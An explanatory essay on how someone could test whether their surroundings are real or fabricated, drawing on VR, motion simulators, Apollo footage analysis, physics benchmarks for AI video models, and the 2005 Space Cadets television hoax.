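A person wearing a headset can put a virtual bottle on a virtual kitchen scale and read 1000 grams, but that reading is no evidence of where the person is, because a program generates it. LaValle (2020), in *8.3.1 Tailoring the Physics to the Experience*, explains that a physics engine, the part of the program that moves objects, should usually match what people expect from the real world. But designers sometimes depart from real physics because seeing motion that the body doesn't feel can make people sick. A falling object in a headset therefore shows how someone wrote the program, whether or not it falls correctly.

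The subject can still use any channel the designer doesn't control. Someone who can reach their own face can feel for the headset. A phone in the wearer's pocket measures the real room, and so does the inner ear.

The subject can also look for an interface artifact, an effect that comes from the equipment and not from the scene. In a headset, the picture lags slightly behind the head. If the lag is 20 milliseconds and the head turns at 100 degrees a second, the scene is two degrees out of place, about four times the width of the full Moon. Headsets hide much of this lag by predicting head movement, so it is easiest to notice when the head suddenly reverses direction.

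### Faking acceleration with a tilted cabin

A motion platform has to deceive the inner ear as well as the eyes. Suppose the picture shows a car pulling away on a level road at 0.2 g. A real car would reach 100 kilometres an hour in 14 seconds and cover nearly 200 metres, which is farther than any platform can move.

The platform instead moves forward briefly and then leans the cabin back. Gravity presses the passenger partly into the back of the seat, which feels like acceleration because the picture leans with the cabin. To point the force in the same direction as in the real car, the cabin has to lean 11.3 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.2.

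The cabin has to lean so slowly that the passenger doesn't notice. In an interview with Eschert (2016), *Perception research with motion simulators*, Heinrich Bülthoff of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics puts the limit at about 0.5 to 5 degrees per second, depending on the setting. At those rates, a lean of 11.3 degrees takes between 2 and 23 seconds. Until it is complete, real movement has to supply the missing acceleration. If the platform's own acceleration falls steadily from a to zero over a time T, the platform travels

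aT²/3

To simulate 0.2 g, a platform must travel 3.3 metres at the fastest unnoticed lean and about 330 metres at the slowest. Bülthoff says that ordinary platforms move only half a metre to a metre in each direction. His institute's cable robot, a cabin held by motor-driven cables, can move within a space of eight by five by five metres, enough for the shorter distance. On an ordinary platform, a sudden and lasting acceleration must either fade after about a second or come with a noticeable lean. A subject who can take the controls can test for this by accelerating hard from rest.

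Once the lean is complete, the passenger's sensations are unreliable. Bülthoff gives the example of an inexperienced pilot flying in cloud without instruments. The pilot responds to inner-ear sensations with a correction that makes the situation worse, and the aircraft falls out of the cloud within about three minutes.

A plumb line or a glass of water doesn't help either, because it leans by the same 11.3 degrees in the real car and in the tilted cabin. The difference is in the strength of the force. Tilting the cabin changes only the direction of gravity relative to the seat, so the total stays at 1 g. In the car, the forward push combines with gravity at a right angle:

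total = √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.02 g

| Acceleration in the picture | Tilt needed | Total in the tilted cabin | Total in a real vehicle | Difference (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 2.9° | 1 g | 1.001 g | 0.01 |
| 0.1 g | 5.7° | 1 g | 1.005 g | 0.05 |
| 0.2 g | 11.3° | 1 g | 1.020 g | 0.19 |
| 0.5 g | 26.6° | 1 g | 1.118 g | 1.16 |

A phone can easily detect a difference of 0.19 m/s². The subject squares the readings from the phone's three accelerometer axes, adds the squares and takes the square root, first at rest and then during the acceleration. Averaging over a few seconds smooths out vibration. Without a phone, the subject could hang the one-kilogram bottle from a luggage scale, which would show 1020 grams in the car and 1000 in the cabin.

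A total of 1 g is suspicious only if the vehicle is supposed to be speeding up, because a real car climbing an 11.3-degree hill at a steady speed has the same total and the same lean.

A designer could raise the total measured acceleration by swinging the cabin on a long rotating arm. But an eight-metre arm would have to turn at 28 degrees a second to add 0.2 g, and the phone's gyroscope would detect the rotation.

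### Rats in a virtual corridor

Even when a virtual scene looks right, the brain may process it differently from a real one. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when an animal is in one particular place. *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity* (Ravassard, Kees and colleagues, 2013) compared these cells in real and virtual corridors.

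Six rats ran along a 2.2-metre track in the middle of a square room that had a different visual cue on each wall. In the virtual version, a harness held the rats' bodies in place while a ball turned under their feet, and the projected room moved in step with the ball. The walls looked almost the same in both versions.

| | Real corridor | Virtual corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Cells recorded beforehand, at rest | 528 | 2,119 |
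| Share of those cells active on the track | 45.5% | 20.4% |
| Average width of the zone where a cell fired | 44.3 cm | 55.8 cm |
| Average firing rate of the active cells | 3.06 per second | 2.71 per second |

The share of hippocampal cells active in the virtual corridor was less than half that in the real one, and the zones where they fired were 26 percent wider. Some cells fired in both directions of travel. In the real corridor, these cells fired at the same spot whichever way the rat ran, but in the virtual corridor they fired at the same distance from where the rat had started. The theta rhythm, a regular electrical wave in the hippocampus, was 8.7 percent slower in the virtual corridor and no longer sped up when the rat ran faster.

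An article in The Conversation attributes the differences to missing signals from the inner ear. But the virtual corridor also lacked informative smells and textures, and Ravassard and colleagues think these nearby cues are the most likely reason cells in the real corridor fired at a fixed spot. In *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* (2018), Chen, King and colleagues let mice turn their heads from side to side in a virtual arena. The mice's cells then produced the patterns typical of a real arena, although the place cells still fired across wider zones.

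The rats in the study ran somewhat more slowly in the virtual corridor, but they slowed down before its end just as they did in the real one. This doesn't show that they realised the corridor was virtual. A human subject can't inspect their own place cells, but can check the kinds of input that the rats were missing. If a phone beeps at every real quarter turn, its silence would reveal that the scene had turned but the body hadn't. Touching a wall where the picture shows open space is even better evidence.

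### Bands on a computer monitor

In *Reality Check*, Olshin (2006) imagines a person who has worn video goggles and headphones since birth, can't compare the televised scene with anything else, and takes it for the real world. One day this person sees a computer lab full of old cathode-ray monitors, each with a band rolling slowly down the screen. A beam redraws the picture on such a monitor dozens of times a second, and each spot glows only briefly. The picture looks steady to the eye, but a television camera out of step with the beam records a band.

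The wearer asks someone in the lab about the band and learns that nobody there can see it. Nothing in the physics the wearer has learned explains this. Olshin argues that the only logical explanation is some kind of equipment between the wearer and the scene.

A wearer who alone sees a band rolling across a monitor may be looking through a camera, but the cause could also be in their eyes, as it is in colour blindness. To test for a camera, the wearer could ask someone in the lab to change the monitor's refresh rate. The number of times the band crosses the screen each second equals the difference between the monitor's refresh rate and the camera's frame rate, so a band that takes four seconds to cross indicates a difference of a quarter of a cycle per second. As the refresh rate changes, the band should slow down, stop when the two rates match, and then reverse. (Olshin writes that the band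 would roll even if both ran at 60 cycles per second, but it would stand still if the rates were exactly equal.) If the bands on all the monitors stop at the same refresh rate, the wearer has measured the frame rate of a hidden camera.

The argument also depends on honest witnesses who see the monitors directly. The StB's agents would have lied about the band, and a program that generated the people in the lab could make them see it too.

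In the second half of the paper, Olshin suggests the double-slit experiment as a similar clue in our own world. Light that passes through two narrow slits makes bright and dark stripes on a screen, because the waves from the two slits reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. The stripes build up even if the light arrives one photon at a time. Olshin wonders whether this pattern could come from interference between the world and our own "goggles", the means by which we experience it.

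He makes the suggestion very tentatively. He admits that it violates Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, because it adds an outer reality to explain one phenomenon. In a later exchange with the biologist Paul Grobstein, he agreed that observations can never conclusively show whether someone is a brain in a vat. He said his aim was narrower, to ask whether someone could detect a simulation like the one in the film *The Matrix*.

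The comparison between the monitors and the double slit is weak. People in the lab could see the monitors without the band, but nobody has a view of the double-slit experiment without the stripes. A long-exposure photograph taken in the lab would show no band, whereas photographs of the double-slit experiment do show the stripes. Quantum mechanics also predicts the spacing of the stripes from the wavelength, the distance between the slits and the distance to the screen. Olshin's hypothesis doesn't, so the stripes are no evidence for it.

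In a more useful example from the paper, someone wearing polarised sunglasses sees a pattern on a car's windows that is invisible without them. The pattern changes if the wearer tilts their head, which shows that the glasses are involved. A subject can test any suspicious feature in the same way. A speck that stays in the same part of the view wherever the head turns is in the equipment or the eye, not in the scene. This method doesn't work if the interface leaves no artifacts, as in the perfect simulations that the philosopher David Chalmers discusses.

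### Measuring gravity from film

Film gives the designer less freedom than a program does, because the camera recorded real objects. A viewer who knows the frame rate and the size of something in the picture can convert frames to seconds and heights to metres, then use the drop formula.

The simplest way to fake low gravity is to slow the film down. If every fall takes k times as long, apparent gravity drops by a factor of k². The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so film shot on Earth has to be slowed by a factor of √6, or about 2.45, to match it. Discover's *Double your Moon pleasure* uses this calculation against the claim that NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio and halved the speed. Halving the speed would make gravity look about 50 percent stronger than the Moon's.

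Timing a jump can't distinguish the Moon from a correctly slowed film. Michelotti and Simon (2025), in *Analytical Methods for Tracking Body Movements on the Lunar Surface*, quote a commentary on the Apollo 16 commander, John Young, who jumped while saluting the flag. He was off the ground for 1.45 seconds. The commentary gives his height as 0.42 metres, which implies lunar gravity, but whoever wrote it calculated the height by assuming lunar gravity in the first place. Its separate estimate of about half a metre gives

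g = 8h/t² = 8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.45² = 1.9 m/s²

This is close to the Moon's gravitational acceleration of 1.6 m/s². But a half-metre jump on Earth lasts 0.64 seconds, and slowing the film by a factor of 2.45 stretches that to 1.56 seconds, which is also close to the observed time.

Slowing film to imitate lunar gravity also slows everything else in the shot. Moon Hoax Debunked's *3.13 The Moon walk proves the moonwalks* (2017) points out that the astronauts moved their arms, legs and hands quickly. Actors would have had to move impossibly fast for those movements to look normal in slow motion. An aircraft flying in arcs can reproduce lunar gravity without slow motion, but only briefly, and its cabin is full of air.

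Slow motion can't hide the effect of air on dust, because it changes how long a grain takes to follow its path but not the path's shape. Without air, a thrown grain keeps its horizontal speed and follows a symmetrical parabola. In still air, a grain of rock 0.05 millimetres across, thrown at five metres a second, would stop moving forward within about ten centimetres and then drift down.

In 2012, Hsiang-Wen Hsu and Mihály Horányi of the University of Colorado tested this on footage of Young driving the Apollo 16 rover at top speed. According to Popular Science's *Proof we landed on the Moon is in the dust*, they chose two series of frames in which the rover seemed to cross the view at a steady speed. They tracked the top of the dust cloud behind the wheels because the grains were too small to follow individually, and they used a wheel to set the scale.

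Researchers at LASP used Apollo footage of lunar dust to calculate a value for gravity within 10 percent of the Moon's, according to their summary, quoted in Skeptics Stack Exchange's *is this an accurate graph re lunar dust from apollo* (2017). They also found that the dust didn't lose horizontal speed. LASP's *Weighty video gives new understanding of Moon's gravity* (2012) concludes that nobody could have shot the footage on Earth.

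Michelotti and Simon argue that errors invalidate Hsu and Horányi's analysis, although they take no position on whether the landings were genuine. They found that an astronaut shot the sequence on film at 24 frames a second, not with a television camera at 29.97. Every fifth frame was a duplicate in the video version that Hsu and Horányi used. The picture was also about 10 percent too wide, the camera moved, and the rover came closer to it during the sequence.

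Most of these objections do not affect the value for gravity. The interval of 1/24 of a second that Michelotti and Simon give between successive frames is correct only without the duplicates. With them, 24 frames of film become 30 frames of video but still last one second, so the total times were right. The stretched picture did make the heights and the calculated gravity about 9 percent too low, because the scale came from the width of a wheel. This error is small compared with the sixfold difference in gravity between the Moon and the Earth.

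Their criticism of the evidence for a vacuum is stronger, and that evidence matters more, because slowing the film would also make motion look as it does in lunar gravity. In one case, Hsu and Horányi measured the dust's position in two identical frames and got results more than 13 centimetres apart. They also didn't track the dust on its way down, and they gave no statistics to support their claim that it kept its speed. Errors of this size could hide a slight drag on coarse grains, but hardly the effect of air on fine dust, which would hang behind the rover in a cloud instead of flying in an arc about five metres long. To fake the arc, a designer would have needed slow film and a vacuum chamber big enough to drive in.

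### Falling and colliding objects in generated video

An AI model that generates video learns from examples how moving objects usually look, rather than filming real ones. In late 2025, objects in such videos typically fell as slowly as they would on the Moon or Mars. The leading models of late 2026 do better, but measurements still show that many of their videos are fabricated.

A viewer often doesn't know the scale or the true speed of a generated video. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQ2QBench*, avoid this problem by measuring ratios. By the drop formula, the ratio of the distances an object has fallen at two moments depends only on the times, not on the strength of gravity:

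h₂/h₁ = (t₂/t₁)²

The score is the smaller of the measured and predicted ratios divided by the larger, so a perfect match scores 1. On tasks involving motion and energy, Seedance 2.5 averaged 0.74 and MiniMax-H3 averaged 0.71 for single objects. A score of 0.74 means the measured ratio is about a quarter too small or a third too large.

Both models did worse when the test compared two objects in the same scene, because they made different objects behave too much alike. This happened in 74 percent of Seedance's videos and 77 percent of MiniMax's. On a logarithmic scale, the median Seedance video showed 33 percent of the predicted difference between the objects, and the median MiniMax video 17 percent.

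If one pendulum is four times as long as another, each of its swings should take twice as long. With 33 percent of the difference, each swing would take only 26 percent longer, and with 17 percent, only 12 percent longer. Comparing two pendulums of very different lengths is therefore a better test than watching one.

Perspective can make a correct video look wrong. If a falling ball is 1.1 times its original distance from the camera at the first measurement and 1.2 times at the second, a true ratio of 4 appears as 3.67. *Principia* (2026), another test that compares pairs of objects, warns that slight differences in how the objects start moving can also look like violations of physics.

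Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, tested eight models on 40 tasks. They gave up to 15 points out of 100 for a coherent picture and the rest for correct physics. Seedance 2.5 had the best overall average, 57.76. The scores varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Correct result | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in connected tubes | the levels become equal | 97.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
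| Light on a mirror | it leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96.2 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Free fall | distance grows with the square of time | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of two equal balls | momentum stays the same | 25.4 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Floating ice melts and releases a stone | the water level falls | 15.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Water in connected tubes is useless as a check because all eight models scored above 93 on it. A stone held up by floating ice is a much better test because the correct result is less familiar, and all eight models scored zero on its physics. The water level should fall when the stone sinks. While the ice holds it up, the stone displaces its own weight of water, but after it sinks it displaces only its own volume, which is less.

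Scoring errors can't explain such low results, because simple animations that followed the correct laws averaged 97.5 for physics. Judging by eye is less reliable, since human raters comparing the physics in pairs of videos agreed on the order only 57 percent of the time.

A model that passes a test once may fail when something changes. Seedance did very well with a single reflection, but scored only 0.50 out of 1 when Cui and colleagues moved the incoming ray and checked whether the reflected or refracted ray changed to match. If there is a mirror in the scene, the subject should therefore check whether the reflection changes correctly when the light moves.

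In a generated video, a dropped object may also hang in the air before it falls. In *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) had models continue real footage that ended just as someone let go of an object. Google's Veo 3.1 and Runway Gen-4.5 almost always made the object fall and land, but it first hung in the air for a median of 0.94 seconds in Veo's videos and 1.73 seconds in Runway's. These two models received only a single frame, which may partly explain the delay.

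Once the fall began, it took 0.21 seconds in Veo's videos, 0.25 in Runway's and 0.20 in the real recordings. For the same height, Veo's and Runway's times imply gravity of about 8.9 and 6.3 m/s². At 24 frames a second, one frame lasts 0.04 seconds, so a viewer counting frames couldn't distinguish Veo's falls from real ones. A longer drop would help, because position errors build up during a fall. *RigidBench* (2026) gives this as the reason all eight models it tested, including Veo 3.1, made larger position errors in free fall than in any of its other four tasks.

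A designer can avoid most of these errors by using a physics engine to calculate the motion and an AI model only to draw it. *Mundo* (2026) does this, and in 20 scenarios that included drops, throws and collisions, its objects stayed within about 13 pixels of the calculated paths on average. Designers may soon be able to choose the strength of gravity too. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) trains a video model with gravity settings from one-twentieth to 20 times the Earth's. A correct fall on a screen is therefore weak evidence that the scene is real, although an incorrect one is still strong evidence that it isn't, as long as the viewer has allowed for perspective and playback speed.

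### Generated worlds that respond to the user

Some AI models generate a world that the user can move around in and act on. In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave matching commands to several of these models and to Unity, a conventional game engine. In one scene, a rolling object was supposed to strike another, which would topple and set off a cascade. Google's Project Genie completed the full sequence in only 3 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 4 to 48 percent.

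In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), Google's Genie 3 scored 61.5 on mechanics in first-person view, while every open-source model scored below 8. Genie 3 also had the highest first-person score for memory, 72.1. A subject can test memory by rearranging some objects, walking away and coming back to see whether they have moved.

A chain of events, such as a row of falling dominoes, is a good test of a generated world like Project Genie's because one mistake can stop everything that follows. It wouldn't expose a world that runs on Unity, which calculates each collision and tracks every object's position. A subject who sets off the dominoes and sees them all fall has evidence against a generated world, but could still be inside an ordinary video game.

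## Choosing checks that the designer has not prepared for

A designer who knows which checks to expect can prepare for them, as the makers of a game engine have for falling dominoes. Preparing for every possible check is much harder. In 2005 a British television company fooled people with a fabricated environment that failed many simple checks.

### A Russian base in Suffolk

*Space Cadets* ran on Channel 4 for ten nights in December 2005. Its producers told members of the public that they would train as cosmonauts in Russia, and that the best would orbit the Earth for five days. Three of the twelve finalists were actors who knew about the hoax. The producers told the other nine that they were flying to Krymsk, near the Black Sea, according to The Independent's *Will dry ice and dazzling lights persuade 'Space Cadets' they are boarding*. The plane circled for four hours, and the journey ended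 at RAF Bentwaters, a disused airfield in Suffolk. The producers had taken everyone's watches beforehand, so nobody could notice that the local time hadn't changed.

BLDGBLOG's *Lunar urbanism 4* (2005) quotes a description of the base that lists Russian plug sockets, manhole covers and light bulbs, along with imported food, matches and toilet paper. Crew members smoked Russian cigarettes in case a contestant found a butt. The New Statesman says the producers also soundproofed the set so that contestants wouldn't hear the parish church bells. The shuttle was a wooden film prop with a cockpit that shook and tilted, and its windows faced a giant screen showing the Earth from space.

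The producers also chose their subjects carefully, looking for people who went along with suggestions. At the auditions, applicants danced blindfolded to no music, guessed the number of rubber eyeballs in a jar after hearing false answers, and looked for faces on cards that showed only dots. The producers turned down anyone whose hobbies were space or military bases, and anyone who could name more than four *Star Trek* characters.

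Even so, the set was full of mistakes. Shortly before landing, the contestants could have seen Canary Wharf's skyscrapers in London, but a producer distracted them with a sing-song. The cars had Russian number plates but were right-hand drive. The studio floor was visible through the shuttle window from some angles, and a moth once landed on the projected Earth. When the engine noise failed at launch, a contestant suggested that the cabin was very well soundproofed.

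Winters near the Black Sea are only a few degrees colder than in Suffolk, so the mild weather shouldn't have made the contestants suspicious, though The Independent also raised that possibility.

During the launch, one of the three contestants who "flew" remarked that "it's like we haven't even left the ground". Paul French, a plasterer, said the spacecraft felt like a caravan, according to a BBC report reprinted in Art of the Prank's *Spaced Out* (2005). He also doubted that a real space agency would weigh its crew on "scales like you get at home". The three contestants grew more suspicious when the pilots held a funeral for a celebrity dog called Mr Bimby, but they didn't learn the truth until the producers revealed it on the last day.

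### The story about near space

The set's biggest fault was that nobody floated. The producers couldn't fake weightlessness for five days, so they explained its absence in the training lectures, which were about 80 percent fact and 20 percent misinformation. Museum of Hoaxes' *Space Cadets* (2005) quotes an early version of the story, in which the shuttle would go only 100 kilometres up, to "Near Space", and weightlessness occurred only in "Deep Space". In another version, gravity in near space was 30 percent weaker and "gravity generators" in the craft made up the difference.

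Gravity at a height h above the ground is

g × (R/(R + h))²

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. At 100 kilometres this is (6,371 ÷ 6,471)², or 0.969 of its value on the ground, so gravity there is only 3 percent weaker. A loss of 30 percent would require a height of about 1,240 kilometres. The first version of the story was therefore right that gravity at 100 kilometres is nearly normal. But gravity is still about nine-tenths of normal at the height of the International Space Station, where astronauts float.

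People in orbit float because they are falling. A craft orbiting at an altitude of 100 kilometres moves sideways at 7.8 kilometres per second. In one second it falls 4.8 metres, but the Earth's surface curves away by the same amount over those 7.8 kilometres, so the craft gets no lower. The crew fall with it, so the floor never presses on their feet. A reader of the Museum of Hoaxes pointed this out the morning after the post appeared, and NASA Watch, in *Oh Those Silly Brits*, asked how anyone could orbit in "near space" at all.

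A craft could give its crew nearly normal weight at that height by hovering on its engines instead of orbiting. Hovering for five days would take as much thrust as accelerating it by 4,100 kilometres per second, more than 500 times its orbital speed. Sceptics can get the numbers wrong too, as another reader did in writing that someone hovering 1,000 miles up would feel almost the same gravity as on the ground. Gravity there would be 36 percent weaker.

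The story changed what the contestants expected without changing anything in the cabin. For someone who knows why astronauts float, a pen that falls to the floor is overwhelming evidence against being in orbit. Someone who believes the lecture expects the pen to fall in near space just as it does in Suffolk, so for them the likelihood ratio is 1 and the check is useless. A subject can guard against this by working out the predictions from facts learned before meeting the designer. The contestants had presumably seen footage of astronauts floating, and could have asked how high those astronauts were.

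### What would have exposed the set

An upright stick would have been enough to tell whether the base was in Krymsk or at Bentwaters. In early December the Sun is overhead at about 22.6 degrees south. At noon it is 22.5 degrees above the horizon in Krymsk and 15.3 degrees at Bentwaters, so a one-metre stick casts a shadow of 2.4 metres in Krymsk and 3.7 metres at Bentwaters. Taking away the watches didn't prevent this check, because the shadow is shortest at noon.

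In the shuttle, the contestants could have tested the view by moving their heads. If the screen was four metres from the eye, a sideways movement of 20 centimetres would have shifted the picture by almost three degrees, or nearly six times the width of the full Moon. The same movement would have shifted a view of the real Earth, 100 kilometres below, by about a ten-thousandth of a degree.

The picture could also have been wrong. From 100 kilometres up, the horizon is only 1,130 kilometres away and about 10 degrees below eye level, so nobody at that height can see the whole globe. An orbit there takes 86 minutes, which gives nearly 17 sunrises a day. The producers planned to show a hurricane over Mexico and a glimpse of Britain through the clouds. A craft passing over both would take about 19 minutes to travel between them, which a subject without a watch could roughly time by counting heartbeats.

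The household scales were more useful than French realised, because their reading would have been much stronger evidence than their type. In orbit they would have read zero. In a hovering craft, they would have read 67.9 kilograms for a person who weighed 70 kilograms at the base. French's objection to the type of scales was reasonable but weak, since even a real agency might buy cheap ones.

The producers would have found it hard to fake a gyroscope reading. A craft that keeps one side toward the Earth at that height turns about 4.2 degrees a minute around an axis parallel to the floor. To reproduce this in the hangar, they would have had to tip the cabin at the same rate, leaving the contestants upside down after 43 minutes.

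### Turning a room to hide the Earth's rotation

The same conflict is subtler if the designer claims that a room on Earth is a cabin in a starship flying straight through deep space. The designer could keep a gyroscope from detecting the Earth's rotation by putting the whole room on a machine that turns the room in the opposite direction.

Suppose the room is at 52 degrees north, the latitude of Bentwaters. The Earth turns at 15.04 degrees an hour around an axis that, seen from there, points north and 52 degrees above the horizon. This rotation has two parts:

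vertical part = 15.04° × sin(52°) = 11.9° per hour

horizontal part = 15.04° × cos(52°) = 9.3° per hour, around a line pointing north

A Foucault pendulum, whose line of swing appears to turn as the floor turns beneath it, responds only to the vertical part. Millersville University's *Experiment of The Month* derives this from the bob's velocity, v. Suppose the bob is moving east as the Earth turns through a small angle dθ. Seen from the room, the bob's velocity changes by v dθ, in a direction at right angles to the Earth's axis. That direction is 38 degrees from the horizontal. The string prevents any change in the vertical direction, so only the horizontal share remains:

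v dθ × cos(38°) = v dθ × sin(52°)

Dividing by v gives the angle through which the swing turns, which is the Earth's own turn multiplied by the sine of the latitude.

If the designer puts the room on a turntable and turns it clockwise at 11.9 degrees an hour, or one full turn every 30.4 hours, the pendulum's line of swing stays fixed relative to the walls.

The turntable does not cancel the horizontal part of the Earth's rotation, so a gyroscope with its sensitive axis pointing north still reads 9.3 degrees an hour. But north moves round the walls as the room turns, so a gyroscope fixed to a table would read 9.3 degrees an hour at first, zero about 7.6 hours later and minus 9.3 after another 7.6 hours. This would not happen in an ordinary room on Earth or in a starship flying straight. A subject who takes only one reading might get zero by chance, but a second reading at right angles to the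 first would show the rotation. A compass needle would drift round the walls once every 30.4 hours, unless the designer hid the Earth's magnetic field with coils.

The designer could instead cancel both parts of the Earth's rotation by turning the room around a tilted axle parallel to the Earth's axis, at 15.04 degrees an hour in the opposite direction to the Earth. The room then keeps a fixed direction relative to the stars, as a gyroscope on a turntable keeps its direction in Indiana University's *Spin and rotation*. A gyroscope inside the room reads zero whichever way the instrument points.

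But the Earth still carries the room round, and the direction of its pull changes accordingly. The vertical at 52 degrees north is always 38 degrees from the Earth's axis. In a room that doesn't turn with the Earth, "down" therefore sweeps out a cone, 38 degrees from its central line, once every 23 hours and 56 minutes. If the floor starts level, its tilt after a time t is given by

sin(tilt/2) = cos(52°) × sin(15.04° × t/2), with t in hours

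The tilt is 9.2 degrees after an hour, 52 degrees after six hours and 76 degrees after twelve. A person would notice these tilts without a gyroscope. Even in the first minute, the end of a two-metre plumb line would move by about five millimetres.

| Room at 52° N | Foucault pendulum | Gyroscope, largest reading | Plumb line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | turns 11.9° an hour | 15.0° an hour | steady |
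| Turned about the vertical | doesn't turn | 9.3° an hour | steady |
| Turned about the Earth's axis | swings about a moving vertical | 0 | moves 9.2° in the first hour |
| Genuine starship, flying straight | doesn't turn | 0 | steady |

A better machine wouldn't help. If "down" is to stay fixed relative to the walls, the room can turn only about the vertical, and that changes only the vertical part of its rotation. At this latitude the other 9.3 degrees an hour always remains. (This assumes that the room stays in one place. An aircraft flying west at about 1,030 kilometres an hour along the same latitude would keep up with the Earth's rotation and escape the problem.)

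The poles are an exception, because there the vertical lines up with the Earth's axis. At a pole, a turntable that turns once a day against the Earth's rotation stops the pendulum's drift, makes every gyroscope read zero and leaves the floor level. A pole also has no twice-daily tide in gravity, because the Earth's rotation doesn't carry it toward the Moon and away again. The subject there would have to measure how gravity changes with height, which requires a good gravimeter. At the equator, the pendulum needs no correction, but the horizontal part of the Earth's rotation is the full 15 degrees an hour.

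### How many checks a designer can survive

A simple model shows why a designer should worry about a persistent subject. Suppose the designer has prepared for a fraction q of all possible checks, and the subject runs k checks chosen at random. The fabrication survives only if the designer has prepared for every one of them:

probability that all k checks miss = qᵏ

If the designer has prepared for 95 percent of checks, the fabrication has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of passing 20 checks and a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing 60. The designer would have to prepare for 98.9 percent of checks to give it an even chance of passing 60.

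Ignoring false alarms, a genuine room should pass all 60 checks, while a fabricated one would pass them all with probability 0.046. A clean run therefore favours the room being genuine by a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.046, or about 22. That would be good evidence, but it depends on assumptions that often fail.

| Assumption | Fabrication survives 20 checks | Fabrication survives 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
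| Basic model, q = 0.95 | 36% | 4.6% |
| A check the designer missed works only half the time | 60% | 22% |
| Checks come in groups of ten that pass or fail together | 90% | 74% |
| The subject prefers well-known checks, 99% of them prepared for | 82% | 55% |
| Half of designers have prepared for 90% of checks, half for all of them | 56% | 50% |

The basic model assumes that a check always works if the designer hasn't prepared for it, but real instruments are noisy and people misread them. If a check the designer hasn't prepared for works only half the time, the chance that any given check misses the fabrication rises from 95 to 97.5 percent.

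Correlation between checks weakens the evidence more. Timing a fall, counting a pendulum's swings and weighing a bottle at floor level all measure the strength of gravity at one point, so a rocket with the right thrust passes all of them and any others like them. If the subject's 60 checks fall into six groups of ten, with each group measuring a single effect, the probability that a fabrication passes them all is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent, and the likelihood ratio for a clean run falls from 22 to about 1.4. Six checks that depend on six different effects would be as informative as these 60.

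Designers can also predict what subjects will check, since people who doubt their surroundings tend to drop things and look out of the window. If the subject picks from a list of familiar checks and the designer has prepared for 99 percent of that list, the fabrication is more likely than not to go undetected through 60 checks.

The last row of the table covers the case where the subject doesn't know q. Designers in that row have still prepared for 95 percent of checks on average, but half of them have prepared for every check, and no number of checks will catch those. A fully computed world might be such a case. After the first 20 or 30 clean results, the subject learns very little from more checks of the same kind.

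There is also no natural way to count "all possible checks", since dropping a key and dropping a coin could be one check or two. The model also assumes that the designer changes nothing during testing, but a real designer can watch the first few checks and repair the environment before the next. The formula is most useful for comparing strategies, such as repeating a check or trying a new one.

### Making the choice unpredictable

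Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s under the name "inspection games". The original application was arms control. An inspector can visit only some of the sites where a country might be breaking a treaty, and if the inspector always visits the same site, the country cheats somewhere else.

Suppose that a subject has time for only one check, either the gyroscope or the view from the window, and that the designer can afford to prepare for only one of them. The gyroscope exposes an unprepared designer 90 percent of the time and the window 30 percent. (The figures are invented.)

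| Chance of exposing the fabrication | Designer prepares for the gyroscope | Designer prepares for the window |
|---|---|---|
| Subject uses the gyroscope | 0 | 90% |
| Subject tests the window | 30% | 0 |

A designer who expects the subject to use the gyroscope, the obvious choice, will prepare for it, and then it never works. If the subject uses the gyroscope with probability p and the window otherwise, the chance of success is 0.3 × (1 − p) against a designer who has prepared for the gyroscope and 0.9 × p against one who has prepared for the window. These are equal when p is 0.25, and the subject then succeeds 22.5 percent of the time whichever check the designer has prepared for. Tossing a coin between the two checks would guarantee only 15 percent.

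So the subject should use the better check only one time in four, because the designer has most reason to guard against it. By the same arithmetic, the designer should prepare for the gyroscope three times in four.

People are bad at choosing randomly, so the subject should use a random device such as a coin. Here, the subject could toss it twice and choose the gyroscope only if both tosses come up heads. The subject should do this just before the check, so that a designer who is watching has no time to respond. If the subject can run both checks, that is better than choosing between them.

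### What the designer can leave out

A designer has to cover only the checks that the subject can and will run. This is why the makers of *Space Cadets* succeeded without preparing for anything like 95 percent of possible checks. Even for a pen falling to the floor, they had prepared only a story to explain it.

The hoax's designers may have covered too many details. A columnist in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* doubted that anyone who expected to fly into space after less than a fortnight's training would notice the plug sockets. The hoax reportedly cost about £5 million, and much of the effort went into details that a traveller to Russia might recognise. The audition that removed space enthusiasts probably did more to protect the secret than these details did.

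A designer can also control the subject's tools and companions. The contestants had no watches, phones or newspapers, so they had to test the set with whatever was in it. The three actors were there partly to reassure anyone who had doubts, and a contestant who confided in one of them would have been telling the producers. One of the actors, Charlie Skelton, went on the flight and knew throughout that it was fake. Even so, the New Statesman reports that he said in the show's diary room, "I know where I am, and yet I don't", and admitted to being only about 70 percent sure at launch that he was still on the ground.

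In J. G. Ballard's story "Thirteen to Centaurus" (1962), the designer has far more control. Thirteen people live in a sealed, windowless place they know as the Station. SFF Remembrance describes it as a slowly revolving dome, 150 feet across, in a hangar on Earth, where scientists have spent fifty years studying how a crew would cope with a voyage to another star. "Hypno-drills" stop the crew from thinking about certain questions. Abel, a clever sixteen-year-old, starts asking them anyway, including "Why is the Station revolving?" (quoted in Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations' *Generation Ship Short Story Review*, 2019).

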